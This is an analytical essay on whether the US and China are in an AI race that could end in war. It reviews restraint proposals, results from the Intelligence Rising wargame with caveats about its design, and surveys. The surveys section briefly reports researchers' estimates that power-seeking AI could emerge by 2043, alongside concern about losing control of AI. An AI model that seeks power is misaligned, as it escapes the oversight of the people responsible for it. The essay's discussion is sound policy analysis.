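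The more promising ideas put something valuable at risk. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States mistreated anyone. An aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack two targets at once. Another idea is an automatic penalty modelled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

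Less drastic measures include stronger congressional control over the use of force and AI systems trained to respect other countries' sovereignty. Some could backfire. New rules for AI-designed weapons, for example, might reassure a rival about how the United States would use them, but might also convince it that such weapons were coming. *Demonstrating Restraint* concedes that the United States seems very unlikely to accept the strongest measures today. It may be easier to persuade a rival that a decisive lead is unlikely than to persuade it that the leader would not exploit one.

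### What players of a race game do

Unlike the laboratory experiments, role-playing games let players choose between matching a rival and attacking it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024 and totaling almost 200 hours. Outside conferences, a session usually had 8 to 12 players. Four teams represented the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent.

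Each turn represented about two years. Every team chose up to two policy actions per turn and decided how to divide its AI research. The teams moved at the same time and could keep actions secret. A facilitator then decided the outcomes, sometimes by rolling dice. The aim was to reach "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

| What happened | How often |
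|---|---|
| Companies raced when all research was public | Almost always |
| The runner-up attacked to stop the leader | In "quite a few" games |
| The two states competed directly, usually after trying to nationalise companies | In a large minority of games |
| China seized Taiwan's chip factories | In around a third of the most recent games |
| Someone used nuclear weapons | In a few games |
| Teams agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly | In few games, and defections were common |
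| A team delayed its final system because of an imminent safety concern | Never, although facilitators offered the choice in almost every game |

The study describes most of these frequencies in words, which makes it impossible to calculate how often a race ended in war. It relies on the memories of three facilitators, who filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Some of the attacks were cyber operations meant to halt or steal a rival's research, which are closer to MAIM's lower stages than to war.

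Teams typically raced first, and attacks came near the end, when one side was about to succeed. This fits a rivalry in which the sides first match each other's efforts and violence starts when the laggard runs out of time to catch up. But more than one team often reached the goal in the last turn, sometimes because one had stolen another's secrets, so the laggard could often catch up without fighting.

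The rules probably encouraged this pattern. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. Its victory conditions reward military and cyber power. The game also has a last turn, after which nobody can retaliate against a player who breaks an agreement. Real governments would have to live with the results of an attack.

The facilitators also helped design the game, decided the outcomes of players' moves, and wrote the study. They acknowledge that this may have pushed the stories in particular directions. The players knew a lot about AI. In at least 25 sessions, more than half worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which is unusually worried about AI.

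None of the in-person sessions took place in China. Of the 43 games, 21 were in Britain, seven in the United States, seven in other countries and eight online. A move by the Chinese team therefore usually showed what people in the West expected of China. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a war game in which "runners-up" regularly go to war, but its wording is so close to that of the Intelligence Rising study that both may well describe the same game, in which case the citation is not independent evidence.

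The games show that well-informed people, given a chance to attack a rival that is about to win, often regard it as a natural move. They cannot show how likely a government would be to agree. Gruetzemacher and colleagues became more worried about a direct military conflict as they ran more games, but the players were responding to rules the researchers had written.

### What surveys ask

Surveys cover far more people but usually ask about the technology or its regulation rather than war. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave an even chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues add that 40% of the researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. These answers bear on how soon a power shift might come and on the danger of losing control of AI, but AI researchers have no special knowledge of how a Chinese or American president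 would react to either.

A 2025 survey of about 3,100 American adults came closer to the question of racing. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded, asked them to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Some 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question did not mention what China would do in the meantime, so the answers don't show whether people would slow down while a rival raced.

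Ipsos asked people in 32 countries in 2024 whether AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. Its online sample in China is more urban and educated than the country's population. The result suggests that the Chinese public is enthusiastic about using AI, but it isn't evidence of whether people there want to beat the United States or fear an American lead. Even a well-worded question about those attitudes would be weak evidence on the likelihood of war, since in either country a few officials acting on secret information would decide whether to attack.

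### Whether there are two racers

All these arguments depend on the assumption that China and the United States are racing for superintelligence, or soon will be. But Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of them may believe it, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government believes regulation helps China.

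Rendall and colleagues find his account persuasive. They see no sign of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and do not think China is publicly talking or acting as if it meant to reach superintelligence first. The American government has not raced consistently either, since it allowed the sale of H200 chips to China. They compare the lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in confrontation exaggerated a foreign threat.

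Public behaviour is a limited guide to whether China is racing for a decisive lead in AI, because a government that planned a secret race would also avoid talking about it. China's chip fund and data centres show that it takes AI seriously, but a country that wanted AI mainly for its factories and offices would invest in both too. The evidence fits ordinary economic competition at least as well as it fits such a race.

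If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, neither model describes relations between the two governments very well now. A government that does not believe a decisive lead is possible has no reason to match or attack a rival's effort to gain one. That could change if American talk of winning persuaded Chinese leaders that such a lead was possible. They would then have a reason to race, or to consider sabotage if they doubted that they could catch up.

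Private companies can also create that impression without any government intending it. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research showing that Chinese military analysts repeatedly treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. In October 2025, NBC News reported that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence, and that some in the United States had noticed.
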